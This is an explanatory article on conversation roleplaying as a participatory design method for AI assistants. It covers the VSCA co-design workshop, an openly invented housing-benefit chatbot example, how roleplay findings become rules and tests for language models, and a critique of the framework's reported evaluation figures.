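# Roleplaying Conversations to Anticipate Problems in AI Assistants

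## What conversation roleplaying is and why designers use it

Conversation roleplaying is a design method in which people act out a conversation between a user and an AI assistant to judge the assistant's design, usually before anyone has built it. Here, an AI assistant is any software that people use by talking or typing to it, from a scripted chatbot to a system built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text). One person speaks the assistant's lines and another speaks the user's, either from a script or by improvising. Afterwards, the players and any onlookers discuss what happened, often using discussion prompts (questions the organisers prepared beforehand).

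Suppose a pharmacy chain plans a voice assistant that reminds people to take their medicine. A designer plays the assistant, and a retired teacher plays a man at home in the evening with his daughter in the room. The designer reads out the reminder, "You missed your antidepressant yesterday. Shall I reorder it?" The teacher gives the scripted answer and the scene moves on, until a pharmacist who has been watching stops them because the daughter has just heard that her father takes an antidepressant. A reviewer reading the script at a desk could easily have missed this problem, because the line is polite and accurate and is only a fault when someone else is in the room.

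### The parts of a roleplay

The scenario sets out who wants what, where they are, and who else is around. In the pharmacy scene, the daughter has no lines, but without her nobody would have noticed anything. One particular user is easier to play than "a user", so a specific scenario also makes the acting easier. Brandt and Grunnet (2000), in *Evoking the future*, take this point from the improvisation teacher Keith Johnstone, who held that people improvise more easily within clear restrictions than without them.

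Someone also has to play the assistant. In *Take it to the Next Stage* (2003), a short paper on how the design firm IDEO uses role playing, Simsarian suggests telling groups that every scene must include at least one non-human role. The person playing the assistant has to say its words to somebody's face, which is a harder test of a sentence than typing it into a specification.

A script fixes the wording, so a group can compare two designs under the same conditions. IDEO's *The power of roleplay* describes a summer camp session where each group of teenagers received two scripts of one scenario, such as planning a trip with friends, and the AI concierge behaved differently in each. Improvisation gives up that control but lets players say things that no scriptwriter thought of. *On the Move with a Magic Thing* (Iacucci, Kuutti and Ranta, 2000) describes an approach between the two, role-playing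 games about future mobile devices in which a designer sometimes acted as game master and introduced incidents for the players to deal with. In some games, players threw dice or drew a card with an unexpected event on it.

After the roleplay, discussion prompts direct the group's attention, since people may otherwise talk about who was funny. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2024) includes conversation roleplaying as a step in its design workshop, with prompts to help participants discuss differences in content, tone of voice and the assistant's personality. A prompt about who else might be harmed would have led the pharmacy group to look for people like the daughter, even if the pharmacist had said nothing.

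The record is what the group keeps from the session. For Sadek and colleagues, it consists of the transcript, discussion notes and flowcharts of the conversation, in a form that developers can work from. Simsarian prefers video, partly because he finds that filming sharpens the performances. The group then revises the lines and plays them again. The pharmacy's new reminder might begin by asking whether this is a good moment to talk, and the group would need to act out that version too, since a man who hears the question four times a day may come to hate it. Unless someone replays the scene, the designers won't know whether their change solves the problem.

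### Why designers do not simply ask

Sadek and colleagues report that several experts advise against relying on direct questions to learn people's values, meaning what they consider important in life, such as privacy, autonomy or trust. Because these values may be "unconscious or unfelt", the experts recommend activities that lead people towards them indirectly. Getting people to express needs, values or worries that they may not state when asked directly is usually called elicitation. The pharmacy could more cheaply send its customers a questionnaire with a list of values to rank. Most would mark privacy as important, but few would add that it matters to them whether their daughter is in the kitchen.

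The fullest argument for this kind of indirectness comes from UTOPIA, a project in which researchers and graphic workers designed computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. Pelle Ehn looks back on it in *Scandinavian Design*. The typographers could name their tools and list the order in which they used them, but they could only show how to handle the knife or what makes a layout good. Ehn compares this to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of knowing how a clarinet sounds, which a person can't put into a sentence the way they can state the height of Mont Blanc. Specifications based on interviews did not work very well. Things improved when the typographers did their work on mock-ups, which were dummy versions of the future equipment. One was an empty cardboard box labeled "desktop laser printer" in 1982, when such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories. At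 a mock-up, a typographer could explain "cropping a picture" by cropping one as he spoke.

We should be cautious about applying this to AI assistants. Ehn reports that the team made other changes too: designers and workers visited plants and trade shows together, talked with other users and spent much more time learning from each other. Nobody ran a comparison to show how much the cardboard contributed. Ehn's typographers also had years of practice in a manual skill, which is different from a value. The analogy is strongest for conversation itself, because everyone has practised it since childhood, and a person who can't define condescension can still hear it in a single sentence.

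Asking users is also hard because the product does not exist yet. Iacucci and colleagues observe that users cannot fully articulate feedback on such a product, and that a written scenario leaves them passively assessing a static description. They point to Focus Troupe, a technique Salvador and Sato developed, in which potential customers watch short plays featuring the imagined product and then discuss in small groups whether it would fit their lives. Acting gives people a kind of substitute experience to react to.

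IDEO had a more practical motive for the summer-camp session. Working generative AI tools already existed, but their slow responses and unpredictable outputs kept distracting the young participants from questions about how AI should support friendships and creative work. Having teenagers play the AI avoided the loading time. IDEO was pleased with the result, but this is a firm's account of a service it offers, and it reports no comparison with interviews. A drawback is that a script removes unpredictable output, which is one of the main ways an assistant built on a language model goes wrong for people.

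### From union projects to product design

The method grew out of work that Scandinavian researchers began with trade unions in the 1970s on the computer systems employers were introducing, starting with Kristen Nygaard and the Norwegian Metal Workers' Union. A 1977 Swedish law required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production, so unions needed their own views about technology. These efforts led to participatory design (also known as co-design), which means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Ehn says openly that he and his colleagues deliberately took the workers' side and rejected the idea that conflicts at work are misunderstandings. UTOPIA, which Ehn and others started in 1981 with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, belongs to this tradition.

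Designers turned to drama because users were bored. Ehn writes that most found design work dull, sometimes so dull that they stopped taking part. In *Playing in Reality*, Ehn, Mölleryd and Sjögren (1990) describe a game from 1988 at the Swedish national board for consumer policies. They built it because the usual system descriptions, though useful to engineers, dealt only superficially with what mattered to users, such as the division of labour and the skills a job would require. Ehn and Dan Sjögren set out the approach in a 1991 chapter, "From System Descriptions to Scripts for Action". As Iacucci and colleagues summarise it, a game about desktop publishing had a prologue and three acts. Players had role scripts and met situation cards, each giving an example of a breakdown. They committed to actions in response, negotiated the conditions, and finished with a plan to take into negotiations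 with the surrounding organisation.

Brandt and Grunnet point out that the players sat round a table with boards and cards and do not seem to have acted anything out. Their own team, which was designing an electronic tool for refrigeration technicians, adapted Forum Theatre. In this form, devised by the Brazilian director Augusto Boal, actors perform a piece, the audience debates it, and the actors perform it again with the audience's changes. The designers acted out a technician's working day among cardboard boxes, and real technicians then directed them.

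In this early work, the technicians' remarks come closest to the foresight that conversation roleplaying promises. One preferred to solve problems himself instead of calling his boss. Another wanted the tool to hold personal information that his boss could not access. A technician who watched the designers use a "crystal globe", a prop that would show the user anything he wished to see, remarked that looking at it while driving would be dangerous. In later terms, the first two remarks express values, autonomy and privacy, and the third identifies a failure mode, which is a particular way a product can go wrong for someone. It is unknown whether an interview would have brought out the same remarks. Brandt and Grunnet concede that they should have asked the technicians what they thought of the drama. They also question how much power the technicians had, because the designers had picked the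 scenario and decided what the props could do.

In commercial design, role playing developed alongside prototyping. In *Experience Prototyping*, Buchenau and Fulton Suri (2000) argued for prototypes that give designers, users and clients first-hand appreciation of existing or future conditions. Fulton Suri's definition of such a prototype includes any representation, in any medium, that helps people understand, explore or communicate what using a product might be like. Rae quotes this definition for computer science students in *Alternate Ways of Prototyping*. A conversation between two people can meet it, and in *The Experience Evolution*, Fulton Suri lists enactment and video scenarios among the ways to explore a new design.

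Simsarian extended role playing to every phase of a project, from the first search for problems to the final presentation to a client. His workshops typically last a half or full day, with 8 to 20 people split into teams of three to five. He claims the technique is distinctive because it puts people "in the moment" and makes them use their whole bodies. Only the first property transfers easily to AI assistants, since people barely use their bodies in a typed conversation. The purpose had also changed since the Scandinavian projects, which were meant to give workers more say over their jobs. IDEO wanted better ideas and a client team that shared one picture of the product. A workshop on an AI assistant can have either aim, and the participants may not know which.

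### Value-sensitive design

Much of the current vocabulary comes from value-sensitive design, an approach developed by Batya Friedman and colleagues that takes account of stakeholders' values throughout the design of a technology. A stakeholder is anyone who builds the technology, uses it or feels its effects. Sadek and colleagues describe the approach as working on conceptual, empirical and technical levels. For the pharmacy assistant, designers working on the conceptual level would name the stakeholders, including the daughter, who never touches the product, and think through which values are at stake for them. On the empirical level, they would find out from those people what they care about, and on the technical level, they would examine how a feature such as a spoken reminder affects those values. A value tension arises when serving one value, or one person's values, works against another.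 For example, the father may want his prescriptions kept private while the daughter wants to know that he is taking them. Prototypes that place values in a realistic setting are an established tool of the approach, and a roleplay transcript can serve as one. Checking afterwards whether a product respects a value is much harder, as Friedman and her colleagues acknowledge.

### Wizard of Oz studies, red teaming and models that play characters

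In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person produces the replies that the user believes come from a machine, so the user reacts to what seems to be a real product. In conversation roleplaying, a person also stands in for the software, but everybody knows it, so the roleplayer can stop, object and rewrite the assistant's next line. The two methods can overlap. Sadek and colleagues cite work by Nathan Freier that used role playing to create Wizard of Oz prototypes and study the effects of giving an agent a personality.

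Red teaming means attacking a finished or nearly finished model to make it fail, so it produces failures that actually happened. Roleplaying can start before any model exists, and it produces conjectures about what might go wrong. The pharmacist's objection would apply to any model the pharmacy bought, but roleplaying couldn't show that a particular model drops its safeguards when a request is in an uncommon language.

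In conversation roleplaying, people play the part of the software to decide how it should behave. "Roleplay" can also mean asking a language model to play a character, such as a strict tutor or a figure from a novel, often for study or amusement. The word "prompt" can cause confusion too, because in everyday talk about AI it means text typed into a model, while discussion prompts are questions for the people in the room.

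## How the VSCA workshop uses roleplay and discussion prompts

The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent (VSCA) framework is the fullest written procedure for conversation roleplaying ("conversational agent" is another name for an AI assistant). Sadek and colleagues posted it as a preprint in October 2023 with a plan for testing it, and later published a version in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* that adds the test results and 14 guidelines. Roleplay comes last in the procedure. Participants first do two activities to work out what the assistant is for and what it must respect, so they start the roleplay with a scenario and a list of requirements the assistant should meet.

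Teams that build assistants already had plenty of advice. Sadek and colleagues cite one count of over 80 documents with guidelines for AI systems and another of over 300 guidelines for voice interfaces. But in earlier research, they had found that practitioners mostly follow their own processes, by trial and error. Developers also often couldn't tell what to do with the results of design workshops. Somebody first had to translate the results into technical terms, and many developers came to see this as a burden on top of their real job. Each VSCA activity therefore ends with a document that builders and outsiders make together and can both use, which design researchers call a boundary object. Slide decks can also serve as boundary objects, but according to research that Sadek and colleagues cite, AI practitioners find slides slow to make and thin as documentation, and only the practitioners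 make them.

In every activity, the builders (developers, designers, managers) work on one task while the outside stakeholders (future users, experts in the field, members of the public) work on another, and then everyone combines the results. The toolkit includes a guidebook, blank cards, information sheets and canvases (templates with labelled spaces to fill in).

In an invented example, a city council wants an assistant on its website to help people claim housing benefit, a payment towards rent for people on low incomes. The builders are two developers and a manager from the benefits office. The outside stakeholders are a tenant who claimed last year, an adviser from a welfare charity and a man who fills in forms for his mother. Sadek also describes workshops in which industry practitioners used the toolkit on a fictional case. An invented case can show how the steps connect, but it isn't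 evidence that real groups would notice the same problems, because whoever invents the case also decides what goes wrong.

### Matching scenarios to capabilities

The builders begin by writing down what the technology could do, one idea to a card. Sadek and colleagues give examples such as collecting data through sensors or questions, inferring one kind of data from another, and carrying out tasks for the user in other software. The builders explain unfamiliar ideas with metaphors. At the council, a developer writes that the assistant could look up a claimant's details in the council's records, and explains that this would be "like a clerk who already has your file open". Everyone understands the comparison, but it hides the fact that the assistant, unlike a clerk, can't see who is asking.

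Meanwhile, the outside stakeholders write value scenarios, which are short stories about someone using the assistant, built around something that matters to that person. To keep the stories realistic, an information sheet lists common design decisions, such as text or voice, website or social media app, and the assistant's personality. The tenant writes about Dana, who left her partner in June and moved into her own flat. Dana's employer has cut her shifts, the rent is due on Friday, and she starts her claim on her phone on the bus home. The card names no values because this activity elicits them indirectly.

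The two groups then match their cards on a canvas. They pair the records lookup with Dana, who has little time and a small screen. Cards that nobody can match go in separate spaces. One is the adviser's story about a man whose landlord demands proof that he has made a claim, because none of the builders' cards would help him. Another is a developer's idea that the assistant could estimate from a claimant's wording whether he is upset. The group discusses both. The man may need a new feature. The developers should probably drop the mood detector because it matches no story.

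### Turning values into requirements

In the second activity, the outside stakeholders review the matched cards and name the values behind them, noting which came from the builders and which from themselves. This is called value source analysis in value-sensitive design, and it helps a group see tensions. For instance, both groups want Dana's claim processed quickly, but Dana wants this because she needs the money, while the benefits office wants fewer phone calls.

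The outside stakeholders next sort the values with a scheme called Values in Action, which separates functional values, about whether a product is useful and easy to use, from values about people's feelings and experience. For Dana, finishing the claim before her stop is a functional value, and not feeling like a suspect is a value about feelings. The stakeholders then write a priority for each value on the back of the cards. Sadek and colleagues expect the sorting to help people rank values and to show developers which part of the assistant each value concerns. The group still has to do the ranking, because the scheme provides no way to weigh Dana's privacy against her time that evening.

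At the same time, the builders write requirements that each name a use case, a technical capability and the values involved. One of the council's requirements is "When someone claims housing benefit, the assistant fills in their details from council records, so that the claim is quick." Under another, the assistant would pass contradictory answers to the fraud team to protect public money.

The whole group then decides which requirements to keep, using a technique called value dams and flows. A dam is a feature that some people, even a few, oppose so strongly that designers should leave it out. A flow is a feature that many people welcome, so designers should favour it. Researchers often ask people about each feature and count the answers, with a low threshold for dams and a high one for flows. For example, automatic form-filling is a flow if 30 out of 40 tenants like it. Reporting to the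 fraud team may be a dam if even five of the 40 say they would never use an assistant that does it.

Sadek and colleagues turned the count into a discussion. Proposed requirements start on the right of a canvas, and the group moves a requirement through the dam to the left once it has changed the requirement and reached a consensus. At the council, the fraud requirement stays on the right because the adviser and the tenant won't accept it in any form. The records lookup gets through after the man who helps his mother asks that the assistant be required to tell people when it uses council records.

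Discussion has an advantage over a count here because participants can revise a requirement instead of only accepting or rejecting it. But it protects a small minority less. On a questionnaire, a shy person's objection counts as much as anyone else's, but in the workshop somebody has to raise it in front of the benefits manager. Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not fully deal with value conflicts or with power hierarchies between participants.

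### Drafting the same conversation twice

In the third activity, the builders and the outside stakeholders separately draft a conversation for the same scenario. They draw it as a flowchart, with boxes for what each speaker says and arrows to what can come next. Because the tenant starts from a blank canvas, she has to decide what the assistant should ask first. If the council's developers had shown her their own flowchart and asked for comments, she might have corrected a few words and left the order of the questions alone.

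Both groups get extracts from Robert Moore's Natural Conversation Framework, a set of 15 basic, reusable patterns for designing conversations with machines, each with several possible expansions. The idea of expansion comes from conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk in everyday life. A question and its answer form a pair, which either speaker can expand. If the assistant asks how much rent Dana pays, she may first need to ask whether that includes heating, and the assistant has to respond before she can answer. She may also misread the reply and ask for it again. People who have never designed a dialogue can easily forget these expansions and write only the questions and the answers they hope for.

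Sadek and colleagues provide the patterns so that the flowcharts follow a standard and developers can use them directly. This helps the developers more than the tenant. Without the patterns, she might begin with the partner and get to the rent much later, and the developers could learn something from hearing it in that order. If she uses the patterns, she may make her version more like theirs before they see it. Outside stakeholders could limit this by speaking their conversation aloud before drawing it.

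### Acting out both versions

When the groups come back together, they act out both drafts. Sadek and colleagues describe roleplaying as a very common technique for co-designing assistants and cite seven earlier studies that used it. They don't specify who should play each role. At the council, the tenant plays Dana both times so everyone can hear the same claimant deal with two different assistants. The drawback is that by the second performance she knows what the assistant will need from her.

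A developer reads the assistant's part in the builders' version: "Hello! I can finish your housing benefit claim in about five minutes. What are your full name and date of birth?" The tenant, playing Dana, gives Dana's. "Thanks, Dana. Our records have you at Flat 6, 18 Corder Street, since June. Do you live there alone?" She says yes. "Great. Your employer reported £1,140 for last month, so I'll use that." "That was before they cut my shifts," says Dana. The developer looks for the right box and reads, "No problem, you can report changes after you've claimed. Shall I send it now?" Dana says, "I suppose so."

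The adviser plays the assistant version written by the outside stakeholders. "Hello. I can help you claim housing benefit, and I won't look at any records without your permission. Are you somewhere private?" Dana says she's on a bus. "Then let's start with something that isn't personal. Do you rent from the council or from a private landlord?" "Private," says Dana. "The rent's due on Friday." The adviser reads, "That sounds very stressful. Before we go on, would you like to see how the council protects your information?" "No, I'd like to know whether I'll have any money by Friday." "I can't tell yet. I'd need your income, your rent and the names of everyone who lives with you. You can type them in, or I can look some of them up." Dana asks, "Which is quicker?"

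Many people reading the two versions would probably prefer the second, which is considerate and asks permission. But when the group hears it aloud, they easily notice that Dana has answered several questions and the form is still almost empty.

### What the discussion prompts bring out

The group then compares the two versions with the help of the toolkit's sheet of discussion prompts. Sadek and colleagues credit the prompts to 2022 work by Beinema and colleagues, and the preprint does not reprint their wording. The council's four prompts are therefore invented as well, and the last one goes beyond the comparison to ask about harm:

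1. Which facts came up in only one version, and who supplied them?
2. At which line did Dana's answers become shorter or colder, and what had she just heard?
3. If this assistant were a person working for the council, what would their job be?
4. Suppose that somebody other than Dana was typing, or reading over her shoulder. What would they find out?

The first prompt leads the group to discuss the address, which Dana never typed. The benefits manager defends the assistant's line, "our records have you at", because the group had asked for the assistant to tell people when it uses council records. He is right that the line meets this requirement, but the requirement is too weak. It had sounded sufficient in the second activity, before anyone had heard a stranger's voice read out Dana's address.

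When the group reaches the fourth prompt, the adviser asks what would happen if the person typing were Dana's former partner. He knows her full name and date of birth, and with one more message he would learn where she lives. The builders had pictured a clerk with an open file, but a clerk would have seen that the person asking was a man. In a real project, a security specialist might well find this fault from the flowchart alone, with less effort. Roleplay is more useful to a group that has no such specialist, or whose specialist has never met anyone hiding from a former partner.

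Both groups find the answers to the second prompt uncomfortable. In the builders' version, Dana goes quiet when the assistant brushes aside her lost shifts. The flowchart treats "I suppose so" as a yes, so the council would calculate her benefit from a wage she no longer earns. In the other version, Dana becomes cold when the assistant says "That sounds very stressful". The tenant had helped write that line as a kindness, and is surprised that it irritates her when she is the one waiting for an answer about Friday. In response to the third prompt, someone compares the first assistant to a salesman and the second to a counsellor who has lost the form. The group wants an experienced clerk who answers the question first.

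At the start of the discussion, the choice seemed to be between speed and privacy, with one version standing for each. It now looks different. Much of what slows the second version down protects nobody. The question about the bus and the offer of a privacy notice cost Dana time, and the former partner could get past both of them and then ask the assistant to look up her details. The step that would protect her is a check on who is typing, and neither group had included one. The group writes a new requirement in the form it used before:

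> When someone claims housing benefit, the assistant may fill in their details from council records only after they enter a code that the council has sent to their phone. Until then, it gives no address, income or name that the user has not typed. (Speed, privacy, safety.)

It adds a shorter one, that the assistant must ask whether the figures are still correct before offering to send the claim. The developer then rewrites his second line, which now answers Dana's last question before she asks it: "I can fill in most of this once you've typed the code we've just texted you. Otherwise it takes about fifteen minutes."

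They act out the new version, and it fails almost immediately. "I changed my number when I left him," says the tenant, still playing Dana. "The old phone's in his flat." The code would go to the person it was supposed to keep out. So the council also needs to know when a claimant last confirmed a number, and to have a member of staff who can check identity another way. Sadek and colleagues describe acting out the two drafts and do not mention acting out the merged version, but this failure is a good reason to do so.

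The new requirements also come late, because they emerge in the third activity and the group settled its requirements in the second. The roleplay record can capture them in its notes on the discussion and any changes, but somebody still has to take them back to the requirements canvas and put them to the group. Otherwise, the developers will receive two documents that conflict on whether the assistant may read out an address.

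The discussion notes may turn out to be the most valuable of the group's records because they contain the reasons for its decisions. A year later, a new developer might find that many people give up when the assistant asks for a code, and propose removing that step. The developer would need the notes to learn why the step was included, since the flowchart shows only that it exists. Sadek and colleagues cite several complaints that design teams fail to record the reasons for their decisions, which leaves later members confused about the team's aims.

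### When the assistant writes its own replies

This procedure fits a scripted chatbot well. A developer can build the council's flowchart, and the assistant will say only the sentences the group approved. In their evaluation plan, Sadek and colleagues likewise turn the roleplay transcript into a script for an assistant. A language model, however, composes each reply as it goes. In *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design*, Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) had already noted how much better neural systems had become at unrestricted conversation on any subject. Nobody can draw a flowchart of every such conversation. On the project's website, VSCA Framework's *Design Conversational AI that Aligns with People's Values*, the team includes chatbots built on large language models among the assistants the framework is for. The preprint more cautiously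 leaves the effect of these models on the framework's requirements to future work.

The objection is a strong one against using the flowchart as a blueprint. It is weaker against the transcript, which also records what went wrong and what people wanted in its place. The preprint gives no procedure for passing this on to a language model, but ordinary engineering practice offers some. Developers can turn the group's conclusions into behaviour rules, which they place in the model input ahead of every conversation. They can add the corrected dialogue to the model input as an example to follow, or use many such dialogues to train the model further. They can also turn each fault into a test, by giving the model the user's lines and checking what comes back. For the council, the rules and tests might look like this:

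| What happened in the roleplay | Behaviour rule | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A name and date of birth were enough to obtain Dana's address | Before the code check, give no address, income or name that the user has not typed | Enter Dana's name and date of birth without a code; a program searches the reply for her address |
| The assistant used a wage that Dana had said was out of date | Get a new figure before offering to send the claim | Enter "That was before they cut my shifts"; a person checks that the reply asks for her current income |
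| Dana asked about Friday and got an offer to read about privacy | Answer questions about payment dates first | Enter her question about Friday; a person who has claimed benefits judges whether the reply answers it |

A behaviour rule is less reliable than a step in a flowchart, because a model usually follows its instructions but can fail to. The council therefore shouldn't rely on a rule to protect the address. The developers can set up the records system to send the model nothing until the claimant has entered the code, so that the model has no address to reveal before then. The old flowchart can still control the few steps where a mistake would do serious harm, such as checking identity and sending the claim, while the model words everything in between.

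Example dialogues convey what is hardest to put into a rule. "Be brief and answer the question first" is open to interpretation, but a page of Dana talking to a competent clerk shows what the group meant by it. However, the model may copy the wrong features. If every example is about a woman on a bus whose rent is due on Friday, the assistant may hurry a widower who wants to take his time. The group would need several dialogues with different claimants, and a single workshop may produce only two or three.

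Dana's lines are hard to reuse when testing a model because they were replies to a particular script. If the model asks about her rent where the developer had read out her wage, "That was before they cut my shifts" makes no sense. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the model the transcript up to a chosen point and judging only its next reply. For a longer test, a person or a second model can play Dana from her scenario card and improvise. Improvising is closer to real use, but two testers may play Dana differently, which makes their results harder to compare.

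Passing a test once is not enough either, since the same model can answer the same words differently on another day. Suppose the assistant reveals an address in one conversation out of every 100. If each test is independent of the others, the chance that 100 tests in a row find nothing wrong is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. That chance falls to 5 percent after about 300 tests. A program can run 300 tests for an address overnight. It is much harder to find someone who has claimed benefits to read 300 replies for tone, so the council is likely to test least for the faults that the tenant was best placed to notice.

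Whatever the developers do, the tenant can't review every sentence a language model will produce, as she could with a scripted chatbot. She can approve rules and examples, but claimants will read new sentences. If the supplier replaces the model, the wording may change again, and the council will have to repeat its tests.

The person playing the assistant also avoids mistakes that a language model may make. The developer who read the part at the council didn't invent a deadline for claims, and he would not have forgotten Dana's lost shifts thirty messages later. A group that has only heard people in the role has little reason to write tests for these mistakes. Organisers could partly make up for this by giving the player a card with a mistake to make, such as stating a wrong rule with complete confidence, and seeing whether anyone playing the claimant notices.

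Applying the method to assistants that act as well as talk takes it further from what the preprint describes. The HIVE CAI Research Lab, the Cambridge group that Sadek now leads, says in its 2026 research agenda, *Human Interactions, Values, and Experiences with Conversational AI*, that it is moving into settings where AI systems have more autonomy and the stakes are higher. The council's assistant already has a little autonomy because it can send a claim. In the roleplay, sending the claim took one sentence, and the scene ended there. For Dana, the consequences would begin a few weeks later, when a payment based on the wrong wage reached her account. The participants would have discovered this only by acting out a second scene set on that day.

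## What the evaluation of the VSCA workshop measured

Sadek and colleagues tested the framework with design workshops, interviews and a survey comparing prototypes. In the abstract of the journal version, they report, without giving figures, that it makes builders more sensitive to values, empowers users, improves collaboration and produces prototypes that embody values. On the project's website, VSCA Framework claims that users felt the prototypes were 50% better aligned with the intended values than a control prototype, and 60% better aligned with the users' own values. The HIVE CAI Research Lab repeats both figures in its 2026 agenda and refers readers to the journal article.

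The abstract, the website and the agenda do not give the number of workshops, participants or survey respondents, or the rating scale. Anyone relying on the percentages should look for these in the article. The website is also partly promotional. According to VSCA Framework's *About* (2025), Sadek wanted her doctoral project to avoid being "just another thesis put on a shelf". This motive is reasonable, but it means the people reporting the gains also want teams to adopt the toolkit.

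### An invented assistant

In the preprint, Sadek and colleagues proposed an evaluation in which a team already building an assistant would go through all three activities with its own stakeholders. *Enabling the collaborative design of value-sensitive conversational agents* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2024) described workshops with teams creating assistants and their stakeholders, and gave preliminary results. On her Imperial College London project page, Sadek writes that industry practitioners used the toolkit on a fictional case. These accounts are compatible if people who build assistants for a living designed an imaginary one at the workshops.

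If the percentages in the lab's agenda come from the workshops on the fictional case, no customer talked to the assistants. Readers might think the assistants were in daily use, because the agenda describes the toolkit as "field-tested" and gives the percentages "across deployments".

An invented case lets several teams work on the same brief, so differences between their prototypes don't come from differences between their products. But it also makes agreement too easy. The council's benefits manager wanted fewer phone calls because his office has to answer them. If the office were imaginary, he could give up a feature to please the tenant without losing anything.

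### Two possible controls

The preprint and the project page describe different controls. In the preprint, an independent conversation designer uses the workshop's brief and one of the participants' use cases to write a script without the framework. Sadek and colleagues wanted this to resemble current industry practice. On the project page, Sadek describes a control prototype that people would design collaboratively without the framework. The website and the agenda mention a control but don't describe it, so neither shows which one the team used. The project page is later and may be the better guide, but it too describes a plan.

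The choice of comparison matters. Suppose the council hires a freelance designer to write a script alone from Dana's story, and claimants prefer the workshop's script. The toolkit may be the reason, but the workshop also included a tenant and had several people working on the script. Any method of involving the tenant might have produced the same gain.

The control could instead be a second group, with another tenant, adviser and pair of developers meeting for the same number of hours with only pens and paper. If claimants still prefer the workshop's script, the cards and canvases are much more likely to be the cause. A council that normally hires a freelancer would learn more from the first comparison, but one that already invites tenants to its meetings would need the second to find out whether the toolkit improves on an ordinary conversation.

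In the preprint's control condition, a freelance designer starts with a use case from the workshop. This helps him, because finding a situation like Dana's is already a good part of the work. However, survey respondents rate both scripts on the values that emerged in the workshop, and Sadek and colleagues do not mention giving the designer a list of them. If the workshop settled on speed and privacy and the designer, not knowing this, aimed for warmth, his script would lose marks. The rating on respondents' own values is fairer to him.

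A large survey would not make up for having only one control script. If 1,000 people compared it with one workshop script, the result would show quite precisely which of the two they preferred, but they might have preferred the other one with a more talented freelancer. Testing the framework itself requires several workshops and several control designers.

### What 50% and 60% could mean

The simplest reading of "50% better aligned" is that the workshop scripts' average rating was one and a half times the control's. If so, the percentage depends on the scale's starting number. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 7, the control averages 3 and the workshop scripts average 4.5, a gain of 50%. If the organisers had numbered the same seven boxes from 0 to 6, the same answers would average 2 and 3.5, a gain of 75%. The difference is 1.5 points on both scales, so it is the better figure to report.

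The averages in this table are all invented:

| Scale | Control script | Workshop script | Difference in points | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0 to 6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 1 to 7 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 50% |

A script that goes from 2 to 3.2 has gained 60% but is still below the middle of the scale, so respondents may consider it poor. A 60% gain can also be smaller in points than a 50% gain. The website's figures therefore don't show that the framework did more for users' own values than for the intended ones.

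If the percentages are ratios of averages, they limit how high the control could have scored. On a scale from 1 to 7, a script can be 60% better only if the control scored at most 7 divided by 1.6, or about 4.4. On a scale from 1 to 5, the limit is about 3.1. The midpoints of these scales are 4 and 3, so on either one respondents found the control mediocre at best. A weak control is easier to beat, which makes it more important to know who wrote it and how.

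The precision of the results also depends on the number of respondents. Suppose each person rates both scripts, the average difference is 1.5 points, and the differences vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 20 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about 0.8 to 2.2 points. If the control's average is 3, that is a gain of 27% to 73%. With 200 respondents, the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 1.7 points. The website's statement that the gains held "in ALL cases" is little help, because it could refer to two cases or 20.

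Even a precise average can hide a serious objection. For example, 40 tenants might all rate the control script 3.5 out of 7. If 35 of them rated the workshop script 6 and the other five rated it 1 because it reports contradictory answers to the fraud team, the average would rise 54%, to 5.4. Yet under value dams and flows, five strong objectors out of 40 might be enough to stop that feature. The survey would need to report the lowest ratings separately to show the conflict.

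### Whether a script embodies a value

Sadek and colleagues take the idea of embodied values from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. These are the values that show up in the prototypes and other things people make during design, rather than before it starts or after it ends. At the council, privacy is an intended value once the group writes it on a card. The script embodies privacy if the assistant in it withholds Dana's address until she has proved who she is. Respondents can't tell from a script whether her address will stay private after launch.

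Researchers had few ways of checking for embodied values. In one, an AI system's makers or outside experts assess how well it serves a list of ethical values. Sadek and colleagues found only one earlier study that explicitly assessed value-sensitivity. In that study, Strikwerda and colleagues filled in an ethics matrix using values that came up in discussions between target users. Sadek and colleagues consider such methods a step in the right direction but open to researchers' subjectivity. *Designing value-sensitive AI*, a review by the same team (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot), applies three criteria to design processes, but a good process can still produce a bad assistant. Asking target users to rate the scripts is an improvement because the people who made the scripts no longer judge them.

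Users can only rate what they notice, though. The plan was to present both scripts through a survey, so respondents probably read the lines without hearing them spoken. Claimants would probably rate the outside stakeholders' script highly for privacy because it promises to ask permission, although that promise would not stop Dana's former partner. They might give a lower rating to a script that asks for a code and never mentions privacy. Since the framework has participants name values throughout, their scripts may also mention values more often than a freelancer's would, and respondents may rate them higher for it.

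Sadek and colleagues call the lack of a metric for value-sensitivity or value embodiment one of the project's significant struggles. They suggest that emotions could be a more concrete sign that a technology respects or violates a value. *Emotional responses to human values in technology* (2022) explores this connection for conversational agents. At the council, emotions would have revealed only some of the problems. The tenant's irritation at "That sounds very stressful" pointed to a real fault in the conversation, but a claimant who doesn't know that her former partner has her address has no feelings about it.

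A standard questionnaire would at least let different teams compare results. In *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*, Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues developed and validated one for people's experience of artificial social agents, such as chatbots and social robots. They argue that researchers need a standardised instrument to validate claims about these agents and replicate findings. Their questionnaire covers how people experience an interaction, which can be pleasant even if the assistant discloses an address.

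A measure of value embodiment would need its own validation. Researchers could begin by asking people to rate two scripts for privacy. The scripts would be identical except that in one, the assistant reads out an address to anyone who gives the right name and date of birth. If both scripts got similar ratings, the ratings would not be measuring whether a script protects privacy.

### What the interviews add

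The preprint acknowledges that its participants and the values they expressed are centred on Europe. The researchers also expected few people to take part, because the workshops and interviews take so much time, and hoped that rich responses would compensate.

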